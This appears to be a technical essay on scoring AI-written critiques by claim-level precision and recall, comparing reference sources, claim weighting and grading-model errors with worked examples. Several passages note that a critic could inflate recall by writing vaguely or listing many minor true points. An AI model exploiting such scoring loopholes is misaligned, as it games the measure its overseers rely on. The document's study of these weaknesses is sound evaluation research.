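| Matched pairs | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one with partial credit | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A careful judge of entailment would not accept H1 for R2, since a notice can break a length rule by being too short. But a lenient judge could give one vague sentence credit for every reason it touches on, and the formula would not limit how much this inflates the score.

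One-to-one matching also has drawbacks. Suppose a critic of the Kevin and Nick answer had written "The answer should be Nick, not Kevin." That sentence entails two of the five reference claims, that the answer is incorrect and that the correct answer is Nick. If the extractor keeps it as one claim, recall is 2/5 under entailment but only 1/5 under one-to-one matching. Sometimes two of the critic's claims imply a reference claim only when taken together. Entailment gives full credit for that, while a pairwise rating considers only one of the two claims at a time.

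One-to-one recall therefore depends on how the grading model splits both critiques, whereas entailment recall depends only on how it splits the reference. Entailment is better if the judge is strict and the aim is to measure what a reader could learn from the critique. The one-to-one rule is safer if the critic has an incentive to write vaguely.

Neither rule stops a critic from raising recall by writing more. Wang and colleagues had every model give a list of the same length, such as its top five reasons. Their references have three to seven points, so a model limited to five reasons can't score above 5/7, or 0.71, on the longest references. The best models averaged about 0.4, so the limit explains only part of the shortfall from perfect recall.

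CC-F1 handles length through precision instead. Li and colleagues also use references with three to seven items, and they average the score only over examples where every model in the comparison chose the right answer. This lets them compare critiques of the same examples, though those examples are probably easier than the rest. The reward model they built with their method on Google's Gemma 3 12B had a CC-F1 of 19.36 out of 100. That is low for critiques that all came with correct verdicts, although the unmatched claims were not necessarily wrong.

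### One expert as the reference

A single expert is the simplest source of a reference, and usually the narrowest. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that explain a chess move to an intermediate player. For each of 125 positions, a language model split published commentary from one expert source, either a textbook or an annotated online study, into claims, which human experts then reviewed. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with access to chess tools, checked the claims in each explanation and then judged how many of the expert's claims the explanation's correct claims covered.

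| Model | Recall without chess tools (%) | Recall with chess tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | 44.0 |

These figures measure how often the models mentioned what one annotator chose to mention. A chess position can have several sound analyses, and an explanation that follows a different valid line gets no credit for it. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't penalise additional ideas.

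In one of their examples, Black checks the white king with the queen. The expert's two claims are that the check forces the king to g1 and that Black can then win White's queen with a rook capture. One explanation calls the move strong and describes the attack accurately, but gets a recall of 0. It deserves to lose credit for omitting the rook capture, which decides the game. Its loss of credit for the first claim is debatable. The explanation points out that White's only other legal reply, blocking with the bishop, allows immediate checkmate, which is why the king has to move.

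Hebbar and colleagues also had two experienced players judge coverage in 25 explanations. The judge model's average recall was 0.33, while the players' averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. The players could add missing points to the expert's list but seldom did, so most of the gap probably comes from the judge model counting only closer matches. The players' scores correlated with the judge model's at 0.73 and 0.75, and with each other at 0.84. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the recall scores, which are probably too low.

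The players rated the experts' lists fully complete for 92% and 88% of the positions. These ratings suggest that the lists cover the main ideas, but not that they include lesser ones, because the players were asked only about the most important observations. People who have just read a list may also struggle to think of what it lacks.

### Several reviewers

Pooling several reviewers' comments gives a longer reference. Suppose a second reviewer of the ten-fault paper names faults 3 to 7. The pooled list then contains faults 1 to 7. Ben's recall rises to 5/7 (0.71), Ada's falls to 4/7 (0.57), and Cara's is 3/7 (0.43). Ben now correctly ranks above Ada, but Cara still ranks too low.

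If the reference kept only the faults that both reviewers named, it would shrink to faults 3 and 4, and Ada and Ben would both score 1.00. Requiring agreement makes each item more likely to be a real fault, but it excludes anything that only one careful reader noticed. Pooling everything keeps those items, but it also keeps each reviewer's mistakes, and somebody has to merge the duplicates.

Two independent lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many faults exist. If the lists contain 4 and 5 faults and share 2, the estimate is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, so when both reviewers spot the same obvious problems, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

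There is some evidence that separate reviews of the same work find different things. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which combining several reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67% on 1,000 verified pull requests. The study combined the reviews being graded, not the references, but a reference based on a single reading is likely to have similar gaps.

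### Peer reviews

Żurawicki and colleagues use human peer reviews as the reference in PRAIB. For recall, they use reviews of 2025 papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. A small Qwen model first copies out the strengths and weaknesses in each review, using one or more whole sentences for each self-contained point. Gemma 3 12B then labels each human point as covered or not covered by the machine-written review. Atomic recall is the share of human points covered, and the study reports it separately for strengths and weaknesses.

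| Reviewer | Recall, strengths | Strengths per review | Recall, weaknesses | Weaknesses per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 7.71 | 0.93 | 10.22 |
| Qwen | 0.89 | 6.08 | 0.84 | 6.93 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 6.66 | 0.77 | 7.06 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.78 | 4.03 | 0.73 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.92 | 5.19 | 0.70 | 4.33 |
| Average of models | 0.89 | 5.93 | 0.79 | 6.96 |
| Humans | – | 3.74 | – | 5.58 |

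The models covered more of the strengths that human reviewers named than of the weaknesses. One likely reason is that praise varies less between reviews. Many reviewers call a paper clear or novel, while a weakness often concerns a single experiment.

The models also wrote more than people did, by about 59% for strengths and 25% for weaknesses. GPT-5 listed the most weaknesses and had the highest recall, while DeepSeek listed the fewest and had the lowest. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but recall doesn't penalize comments that match nothing in the reference. GPT-5's recall of 0.93 could reflect good judgment, or it could result from making ten comments when the reference had only five or six.

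DeepSeek covered 70% of the weaknesses humans listed, or about 3.9 of an average 5.58, but it listed only 4.33 weaknesses per review. If each comment could match only one human point, about nine in ten of DeepSeek's comments would have to match something a human wrote. This calculation is rough, because recall may be lower for reviews with many weaknesses, but it suggests that the grading model often let one comment cover several human points or accepted loose matches.

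Low agreement between human reviewers supports this suspicion. In Gusev's study, two reviews of the same ICLR paper shared at most about a fifth of their problems on average, and less than half under the looser rule. The studies used different units and papers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, models are unlikely to agree with a human reviewer several times as often as another human does, unless "covered" means something much broader in PRAIB. The comparison lacks a recall score for one human reviewer against another, which would show how good 0.79 is.

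Żurawicki and colleagues acknowledge that some human reviews may contain text written by language models. They chose 2025 papers so that the models were less likely to have seen the reviews in training, but reviewers were also more likely to have used a model by then. Some of the recall could therefore be agreement between models.

### References from models and code analysis tools

A strong model can write a reference for any answer at little cost, as GPT-4 did for Sun and colleagues, but the reference will omit any fault the model can't detect. If the critic is a similar model and misses the same fault, the omission doesn't lower its recall, which can be perfect even when both models miss the main problem.

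Models can narrow a test in other ways. For CR-Bench-v2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reference comments and also filtered out defects it classified as undetectable. This may have removed some defects that a human reviewer could have caught, according to the benchmark's list of limitations.

Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2024) built *CRScore*, which combines a model with code analysis tools to grade comments on code changes. They started from the problem that the existing dataset has only one human comment per change. In one example, the human reviewer asks whether a function call might slow the program down, while a model's comment questions an odd check in the same code. Both comments are reasonable, but they make different points, so using either as the reference gives the other a recall of zero.

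CRScore's references, which Naik and colleagues call pseudo-references, come from two sources. A small language model describes what the change does and what it might lead to. Analysis tools for Python, Java and JavaScript add problems such as unused variables and syntax errors. A second model turns each pseudo-reference and each sentence of the review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can calculate how similar they are. The recall-like score is

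comprehensiveness = (pseudo-references with a similar enough sentence in the review) / (all pseudo-references),

where "similar enough" means a similarity above 0.7314. One sentence can cover any number of pseudo-references, so the score has the same weakness for broad statements as entailment. It also measures coverage of topics more than of faults, because many of the pseudo-references simply describe the change. A review that restated them without finding anything wrong could score well.

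Two of the researchers checked the language model's claims on 300 code changes, 100 in each programming language.

| Language | Correct claims (%) | Wrong or unverifiable claims (%) | Missing claims added per 100 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 83.65 | 16.35 | 5.77 |
| Java | 79.09 | 20.91 | 8.89 |
| JavaScript | 85.21 | 14.79 | 2.51 |

The lists look nearly complete on this evidence, but the researchers, like the chess players, were adding to lists they had already read. A separate check found clearer signs of gaps. Reviews that CRScore rated far lower than people did had an average of 2.44 pseudo-references, compared with 4.76 overall. With such a short list, a reviewer who raises something else has little chance of getting credit. Naik and colleagues suggest adding tools for security and efficiency problems, but analysis tools are best at finding known bad patterns and would still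 often miss code that is tidy but does the wrong thing.

The single human comments did poorly as references in their study. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers rated them 1.88 for comprehensiveness, about the same as the 1.84 average for nine automatic systems and well below the 2.65 for GPT-3.5. The comparison somewhat favours the systems, because the raters worked from a corrected list of pseudo-references, and a human comment about anything not on that list would have looked incomplete. Still, a low score is what one would expect from a programmer who mentions only one concern.

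### Tasks with many good critiques

All these sources work best when competent critics would mostly raise the same points. Sun and colleagues say recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, because a story can improve in many directions and good critics will suggest different ones. One critic might want a faster opening and another a less sympathetic narrator. Neither is wrong to leave out the other's suggestion, and a list of every useful suggestion would be very hard to collect.

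Wang and colleagues nevertheless built a creative writing test with human reasons as the reference. Three annotators labelled each of 350 examples, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Models ranked in much the same order on this test as on the researchers' main test, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so recall can still produce stable comparisons on creative work. But the 143 examples removed, 41% of the total, included many of the cases that Sun and colleagues were worried about.

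## Whether every claim should count equally

A plain ratio counts every claim equally. In a critique with ten claims, each one moves precision by a tenth, whether it concerns the final answer or the layout. The claims in the reference critique also count equally toward recall.

Suppose someone asks how much syrup to give a 20 kg child when the dose is 15 mg per kg and the syrup contains 50 mg per ml. The answer reads "15 × 20 = 300 mg, and at 50 mg per ml that is 60 ml." The correct amount is 6 ml. One critic writes:

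> The final dose of 60 ml and the figure of 300 mg are both correct. The answer shows the multiplication and labels both results with units, but it does not write out the division.

Another critic writes less:

> The dose of 60 ml is ten times too large. The answer also leaves out the units.

The reference critique makes five claims. One is that the dose is ten times too large, and the other four are the minor points that the longer critique gets right.

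| Critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shorter | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.29 |

The longer critique wins easily, although anyone who trusted it would give the child a tenfold overdose.

### The argument against equal weights

A grader wants the more useful critique to score higher, and faults differ in how much they matter to the person using the answer. An overdose can harm a child, unlike a division step left unwritten. A plain ratio ignores that difference, so a false claim about the dose lowers a critique's score no more than a false claim about the units. Minor true remarks are also easy to produce, so a critic who gets the main point wrong can make up the lost score with a few of them. A plain ratio will therefore sometimes rank the worse critique higher. The Kevin and Nick critique kept a precision of 0.71 for the same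 reason.

Someone who wants to know how often a critic's statements are true can reject the argument at its first step, because counting them all equally suits that purpose. The argument also has little force when a critique contains only serious points, because there are no minor ones to dilute them.

### Truth, relevance and importance

A claim can be true without having much to do with the task, and it can be relevant without affecting the verdict.

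| Claim about the syrup answer | True? | Relevant to the task? | Important for the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millilitre is a thousandth of a litre | Yes | No | No |
| The answer does not write out the division | Yes | Yes | No |
| The dose is ten times too large | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dose of 60 ml is correct | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that a false claim can be important. A grader who gave low weights to false claims would penalize the longer critique too little for its worst mistake, so the grader has to set the weights without regard to truth.

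*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho et al., 2026) makes similar distinctions for peer review. It calls a review point sound if its premises are correct. It also rates, from 0 to 3, how directly the point challenges one of the submission's main claims and how seriously it undermines that claim. A point that gets at least 2 on both is "substantive". GPT-5.4 applied these rules to 23,215 points from human and machine-written reviews of 989 conference submissions. It labelled 27.1% sound and substantive, 27.9% sound but not substantive, and 45.0% not sound. Precision for the whole collection would therefore be 55% if points only had to be sound and 27% if they also had to be substantive.

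Scoring criticisms on significance as well as correctness can reverse a comparison between reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant the correct ones were, and then whether those of at least marginal significance had enough evidence. For the best human reviewer of each paper, 92.3% of criticisms were correct on average, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms had a higher average significance (1.61 against 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 2), and a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards (60.0% against 48.2%).

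Part of that lead may come from the instructions, which limited GPT-5.2 to five criticisms per paper. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and a reviewer limited to five will probably leave out the minor ones.

### Core claims, weights and separate verdicts

The simplest remedy is to count only the claims that matter, as RM-NLHF does in both critiques. Ryu and colleagues keep only sound and substantive points in the reference, but leave every point in the denominator of precision, so a true but minor point lowers a critic's precision as much as a false one. Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 73.8% and a precision of 29.3%. Ryu and colleagues attribute this pattern of high recall and low precision in leading models to unsupported claims, but by their definition a long list of true but minor points would produce it too.

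A less drastic remedy is to give each claim a weight w. With T and E as before, where T(hᵢ) is 1 for a true claim and E(rⱼ) is 1 for a covered reference claim, the weighted scores are

P_w = Σ w(hᵢ)T(hᵢ) / Σ w(hᵢ)

R_w = Σ w(rⱼ)E(rⱼ) / Σ w(rⱼ)

With equal weights, these are the ordinary precision and recall. Suppose claims about whether the dose is right have a weight of 8 and all others a weight of 1. The longer critique's precision and recall both become 4/12, or 0.33. The shorter critique's precision becomes 8/9 and its recall 8/12, for an F1 of 0.76.

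| Method | F1, longer critique | F1, shorter critique |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Dose claims count 2 times as much | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Dose claims count 4 times as much | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Dose claims count 8 times as much | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Core claims only, minor claims dropped | 0 | 1.00 |
| Core claims only, minor claims count against precision | 0 | 0.67 |

The shorter critique moves ahead once the dose counts more than √10 (about 3.2) times as much as a minor point. Weights therefore correct the ranking only if they are far enough apart.

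Another option is to score the verdict separately. The longer critique would then have a wrong verdict and a precision of 1.00 on its other four claims, which describes it better than any single number. Wang and colleagues take this approach in RM-NLHF, where the reward for a wrong verdict is 0, however good the rest of the critique is. For a correct verdict, the reward is 1, plus a bonus if the critique is sound.

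Scoring the verdict still can't replace scoring the claims. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) describes a paper that three AI review systems all correctly rejected. One system found all three technical objections that had led to the paper's rejection, while another found none and concentrated on notation. Jin therefore reports the verdict, the share of concerns found and the weight given to each concern as separate results.

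### Weights in tests of factual text

Several metrics from 2025 and 2026 put importance into precision or recall, but their developers tested them on factual answers, not on critiques.

Wanner and colleagues have GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether the claim is true. They compute precision over only the vital claims. To test this, they took answers to 6,733 questions and had a model either remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each answer. The table shows average precision before and after the model falsified that information.

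| Questions | Precision | Original answers (%) | Falsified answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | All claims | 82.6 | 76.6 |
| Single answer | Vital claims | 72.8 | 48.7 |
| Open-ended | All claims | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Vital claims | 82.7 | 75.4 |

Counting only vital claims made the score about four times as sensitive for questions with a single answer, but helped little with open-ended ones. Open-ended answers averaged about 11 vital claims, compared with about 4 for single-answer questions, so one false claim had less effect on an open-ended answer's score. A critique of a short calculation is probably closer to the single-answer case, and a review of a whole paper to the open-ended one.

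A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong. It caught 89.5% of the falsified single-answer responses, but it also flagged 45.0% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real mistakes, but under this rule one error in labelling or checking a vital claim is also enough to fail the whole answer.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) weights each fact by how many of three models mention it when answering the question. The weight is 4 if all three do, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. The resulting F1 correlated at 0.70 with human ratings, but the test didn't include an unweighted score, so it can't show that the weights helped. The weights are also so close together that giving the overdose a 4 and the minor points a 2 would still leave the longer syrup critique ahead. Frequency is also hard to use for weighting false claims, since good references won't contain them, however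 much harm they could do.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply weights only to recall. A model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how essential it is compared with the other facts. If a fact's ratings are r and s, its weight is

w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two. A fact rated 1 on both therefore counts for nothing. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. If critics behave the same way, weighting would raise their recall, and a plain ratio would make them look worse at finding serious faults than they are.

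### The test on 49 critiques

The most direct evidence about critiques comes from Wang and colleagues' 49 hand-labelled critiques. The table compares the accuracy of the direct judge, F1 over all claims, and F1 over core (decisive) claims, with the number of critiques each method got right in brackets.

| Grading model | Direct judge | All claims, F1 | Core claims, F1 | Gain from core claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
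| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 (36) | 0.86 (42) | 0.92 (45) | +3 critiques |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.49 (24) | 0.78 (38) | 0.86 (42) | +4 critiques |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 (13) | 0.76 (37) | 0.73 (36) | −1 critique |

Gemini's recall over all claims gave the best result, at 0.94, or 46 critiques. Its F1 over core claims gave one critique fewer.

A difference of three critiques is weak evidence that core claims work better. At best, the two methods disagreed on only those three, and core claims were right every time. Three disagreements would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and GPT-5 mini's four would do so an eighth of the time. If the methods also disagreed on other critiques and those differences cancelled out, the evidence is weaker still. Determining whether a gap of six percentage points is real would probably take a few hundred critiques.

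The direct judge trails by more, but it never saw the human critique, so its results say little about whether claims should count equally.

Across the three models' 147 judgments, switching from all claims to core claims raised the number of correct judgments from 113 to 121 with precision and from 117 to 123 with F1, but left it at 123 with recall. This again suggests that the main benefit is a smaller penalty for unmatched points. The 147 judgments are not independent, though, because the three models judged the same 49 critiques.

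The two conditions were also less different than their names suggest. Both prompts printed in the paper instruct the grading model to count only the fatal error if the human critique names one, and both describe an argument as a decisive reason that could justify the choice by itself. The main difference is that the core prompt also explicitly instructs the model to ignore minor points. A prompt that really counted every remark might have done worse, or might have shown that minor remarks contain useful information.

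### Who decides what matters

One objection to all these remedies is that importance is also a judgment, usually made by the grading model, and small differences in that judgment can change the result. Under Jafari and colleagues' formula with α and β equal, a claim rated 5 on both scales weighs four times as much as one rated 2 on both, but only twice as much as one rated 3. If the overdose claim is rated 5 on both scales, the shorter syrup critique scores higher than the longer one when the minor points are rated 2, but lower when they are rated 3.

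Models also seem prone to misjudging importance. Jin tested four AI review systems in six configurations on 48 papers about AI safety and alignment. Most of the single-agent systems treated 25–55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive reasons to reject. One, running on Claude Opus, marked 49% of its concerns as decisive for accepted papers and 52% for rejected ones, so its severity ratings barely distinguished the two groups. In one case, a human reviewer had raised a moderate concern that a measure lacked formal validation, which the authors later resolved. The system treated this as a fatal flaw. A grading model with the same tendency would give nearly every claim a high weight, which would bring the score back towards equal weighting.

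People disagree about importance as well. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the scales, since significance had three levels and correctness two. Most criticisms were also rated correct, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that adjusts for chance, is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 and 0.44, because lopsided labels can distort kappa.

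Ryu and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Three experts rated 226 review points, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.64 for soundness and 0.56 for severity. GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with the experts' about as well as the experts' did with one another. If this much disagreement ruled out weighting by severity, it would cast nearly as much doubt on the truth labels that every version of precision needs.

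Jin answers the objection by taking importance from a source outside the grading model, the decision of the area chair, who is the senior reviewer weighing the reviews and the authors' responses. Someone had to act on that judgment, which is an advantage, but Jin acknowledges that the standard is noisy. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in which one committee rejected about half of the papers that another had accepted. Jin's method also assumes that accepted papers have no decisive faults, so a system would lose credit for finding a fatal error that the area chair had missed.

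Equal weights also involve a judgment about importance. They imply that an overdose and an unwritten division matter equally, which almost nobody would defend. They also make a fault's weight depend on how the extractor splits it, so a fault split into three claims counts three times as much as one kept whole.

A grader who is unsure of a weight can check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights. The shorter syrup critique scores higher at any ratio above 3.2, so people will choose it whether they think the overdose matters ten times or a thousand times as much as a missing line of working. If a ranking changes between weights of 2 and 3, the grader should report that the two critiques are too close to rank.

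## How the grading model's errors change the scores

The grading model can go wrong when it splits a critique and again when it judges the claims. Suppose a recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of rice, and the question is how many kilograms 10 people need. The answer reads "300 / 4 = 75 g each, and 75 × 10 = 750 g, which is 7.5 kg." The correct amount is 0.75 kg. A critic writes:

> The figure of 7.5 kg is wrong and should be 0.75 kg. The mistake is in the conversion to kilograms, where the answer multiplies 750 by 100 instead of dividing it by 1,000. The answer shows its working but does not give the amount for one person.

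Splitting the critique carefully gives six claims, four of them true. The two false claims are that the answer multiplies 750 by 100 (it divides by 100) and that it doesn't give the amount for one person (it gives 75 g). Precision is 4/6, or 0.67.

### Errors in splitting

The table gives an example of each kind of splitting error and the precision that results if the grading model then judges every listed claim as accurately as the claim's wording allows.

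| Error | What happens to the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six claims | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Missed claim | The claim about multiplying by 100 disappears | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Invented claim | The list gains "The answer uses the wrong number of people", which the critic never wrote | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Merged claims | "The answer shows its working but does not give the amount for one person" becomes one false claim | 3/5 = 0.60 |
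| Over-split claim | The claim about multiplying becomes "The conversion starts from 750 g", "750 should be divided by 1,000" and "The answer multiplies 750 by 100" | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Repeated claim | The list has both "7.5 kg is wrong" and "The total is incorrect" | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Lost context | "The figure should be 0.75 kg" stands alone, and the grading model takes "the figure" to be one person's rice | 3/6 = 0.50 |
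| Reversed meaning | The list says that the answer gives the amount for one person | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Whether precision rises or falls also depends on which claim the error affects. Missing a true claim instead of a false one would lower precision to 3/5, or 0.60. Missed claims are the hardest errors to notice later because they don't appear in the list.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found similar errors in fact-checking when they looked at texts that a checking model had judged correctly as a whole but got wrong after splitting. One text reported that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. The split kept the cancellations but dropped the reason. Another text falsely claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the splitting model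 turned this into four claims saying they had not. If a splitting model did the same to a critique, it would turn the critic's mistakes into true claims before anyone checked them.

Restoring lost context can also introduce errors, as the bus critique showed. *DnDScore*, by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, describes the same tension in fact-checking.

### How splitting changes a claim's weight

Most of these errors fit one formula. If the splitting model turns original claim i into kᵢ units, and the grading model judges tᵢ of those units true, then

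precision = Σtᵢ / Σkᵢ

Every kᵢ is 1 when the splitting is correct. A missed claim has kᵢ = 0, and a claim that is over-split or repeated has kᵢ > 1. An invented claim adds a unit that belongs to no original claim.

The claim about multiplying by 100 shows what happens when k changes. It has a weight of one sixth in the correct list. Suppose the splitting model breaks the critic's sentence into "The answer multiplies 750 by 100", "The conversion makes the number larger" and "The answer treats a kilogram as lighter than a gram". All three are false, so precision falls from 0.67 to 4/8, or 0.50, and this one mistake now makes up three eighths of the list. If the model instead splits the same sentence into the three pieces in the table, two of them are trivially true and precision rises to 0.75.

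Splitting everything more finely doesn't necessarily change the score. If all the pieces of a claim are true when the claim is true and false when it is false, then

precision = π + Cov(k, T) / k̄

where π is the precision with correct splitting, T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, k̄ is the average number of pieces per claim, and Cov is the covariance. In the example with three false pieces, k̄ is 4/3 and the covariance is −2/9, which gives 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50. If the model had split every claim into three, the covariance would have been zero. The score therefore shifts when the model splits false claims more finely than true ones, or the reverse. That could easily happen if a critic's mistakes tend to be in long, specific sentences and the correct remarks are short.

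Recall works the same way. If reference claim j becomes kⱼ units, of which the grading model judges eⱼ covered, recall is Σeⱼ / Σkⱼ. Suppose the reference critique of the rice answer makes five claims:

- The figure of 7.5 kg is wrong.
- It should be 0.75 kg.
- The mistake is in the conversion to kilograms.
- The answer divides 750 by 100 instead of by 1,000.
- A comparison with the 300 g for four people would have exposed the mistake.

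The critic covers the first three of the five claims, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. If the splitting model breaks the claim about dividing by 100 into three pieces that the critic doesn't cover, recall falls to 3/7, or 0.43. If two of the pieces are "The conversion starts from 750 g" and "750 should be divided by 1,000", which the critic does cover, recall rises to 5/7, or 0.71. If the splitting model leaves the claim out, recall rises to 3/4, or 0.75.

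Using the same reference list for every critic doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two critics each cover three of five reference claims, but only the first covers a particular claim. If the splitting model breaks that claim into three, the first critic's recall rises from 3/5 to 5/7 and the second's falls from 3/5 to 3/7.

### Errors in judging

Now suppose the splitting is perfect and only the judging goes wrong. Let π be the true precision, a the share of true claims that the grading model passes, and b the share of false claims that it rejects. The true claims make up a share π of the list, and the grading model passes aπ of them. The false ones make up 1 − π, and it wrongly passes (1 − b)(1 − π). On average, then,

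observed precision = aπ + (1 − b)(1 − π)

With a = b = 0.88, a true precision of 0.90 comes out as 0.792 + 0.012, or 0.80, and a true precision of 0.70 comes out as 0.616 + 0.036, or 0.65. The better critic loses more, so a real gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.15. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed precision = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)π

The difference between any two critics' scores is multiplied by a + b − 1, which is 0.76 here. With these values, scores below 0.50 come out too high because there are more false claims to pass by mistake than true claims to reject by mistake.

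Someone who knows a and b can undo the average error:

π = (observed precision + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

An observed precision of 0.65 is corrected to 0.53/0.76, or 0.70. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires a + b to be greater than 1, since a grader with a + b = 1 passes true and false claims equally often, so its scores contain no information about precision. Both a and b must also be measured on claims like the ones being graded, and the critiques must be split into claims correctly. The correction is for averages over many critiques, since a single critique with no passing claims would get a corrected precision of −0.16.

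Overall accuracy isn't enough to make the correction. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 88% of the claims in MetaCritique's model-written critiques, and 71.9% of those claims were true. A grader with a = b = 0.88 would have that accuracy, and so would one with a = 0.95 and b = 0.70.

| True precision | Observed, a = b = 0.88 | Observed, a = 0.95 and b = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
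| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The more lenient grader scores good critics nearly correctly but gives weak ones scores that are too high. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fact-checking, where the kind of labelling error mattered more than overall accuracy.

The rates can also change with how the model splits the text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checking models did not perform best on claims of the size that a standard splitting prompt produced. Values of a and b estimated with one splitting rule may therefore be wrong for another.

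The same formulas apply to recall, where a is the share of covered reference claims that the grading model marks as covered and b is the share of uncovered ones that it marks as uncovered. A strict grading model, such as the one in the chess study, has a low a and makes measured recall too low, while a lenient one has a low b and makes it too high.

### How much one critique can tell

Even a perfect grader would give an imprecise picture of a critic from one critique. The model-written critiques in Sun and colleagues' test set had about 8 claims each, of which about 72% were true. If each of a critic's claims is true with probability 0.72, independently of the others, the standard error of precision on one critique is

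√(0.72 × 0.28 / 8) ≈ 0.16

If two critics are each graded on one such critique, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.22, so a gap of 0.20 is very weak evidence that one critic is better. Over 100 critiques, the standard error of each critic's score falls to about 0.016.

But claims in one critique are rarely independent. A critic who misreads the question may get several claims wrong at once. If the correlation between any two claims in a critique is 0.2, the standard error for one critique rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Correcting the score for judging errors also increases the standard error, because the formula divides by 0.76. The correction alone raises it from 0.16 to 0.21.

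Judging errors also add noise to the scores. If a grader with a = b = 0.88 makes its mistakes at random, its score for a fixed critique of eight claims has a standard deviation of 0.11, and grading the critique again would reveal this variation. But a model that mislabels a claim for a consistent reason will probably repeat the error, making its scores look more reliable than they are.

### What studies of fact-checking found

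The best evidence on how much the splitting method affects scores comes from fact-checking. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, and scored the same texts after splitting them in seven ways. Average precision ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the splitting method.

Most of that range comes from one poor method, which relied on a grammar parser. Only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences, and it produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six methods prompted a language model, and their averages were between 33.0% and 35.3%. Two of them averaged 33.0%, although one produced 20.2 claims per biography and the other 43.5. The covariance formula predicts this when finer splitting affects true and false claims about equally.

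The ranking of the biography writers also depended on the splitting method. GPT-4 came first with all six prompts but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B. Ordinary differences between prompts therefore had little effect on the top of the ranking, unlike the parser, which often garbled the text.

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text helps a model decide if evidence supports the text. They used splitting prompts from three projects, VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts the model accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects. This is (a + b)/2 in the notation above, but with a and b calculated for whole texts. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the average number of claims in brackets.

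| Texts | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 (2.6) | 56.3 (3.1) | 56.9 (3.9) |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 (2.6) | 76.8 (3.1) | 71.1 (3.9) |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 (5.1) | 58.8 (5.4) | 56.3 (8.7) |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 (5.1) | 64.4 (5.4) | 57.9 (8.7) |

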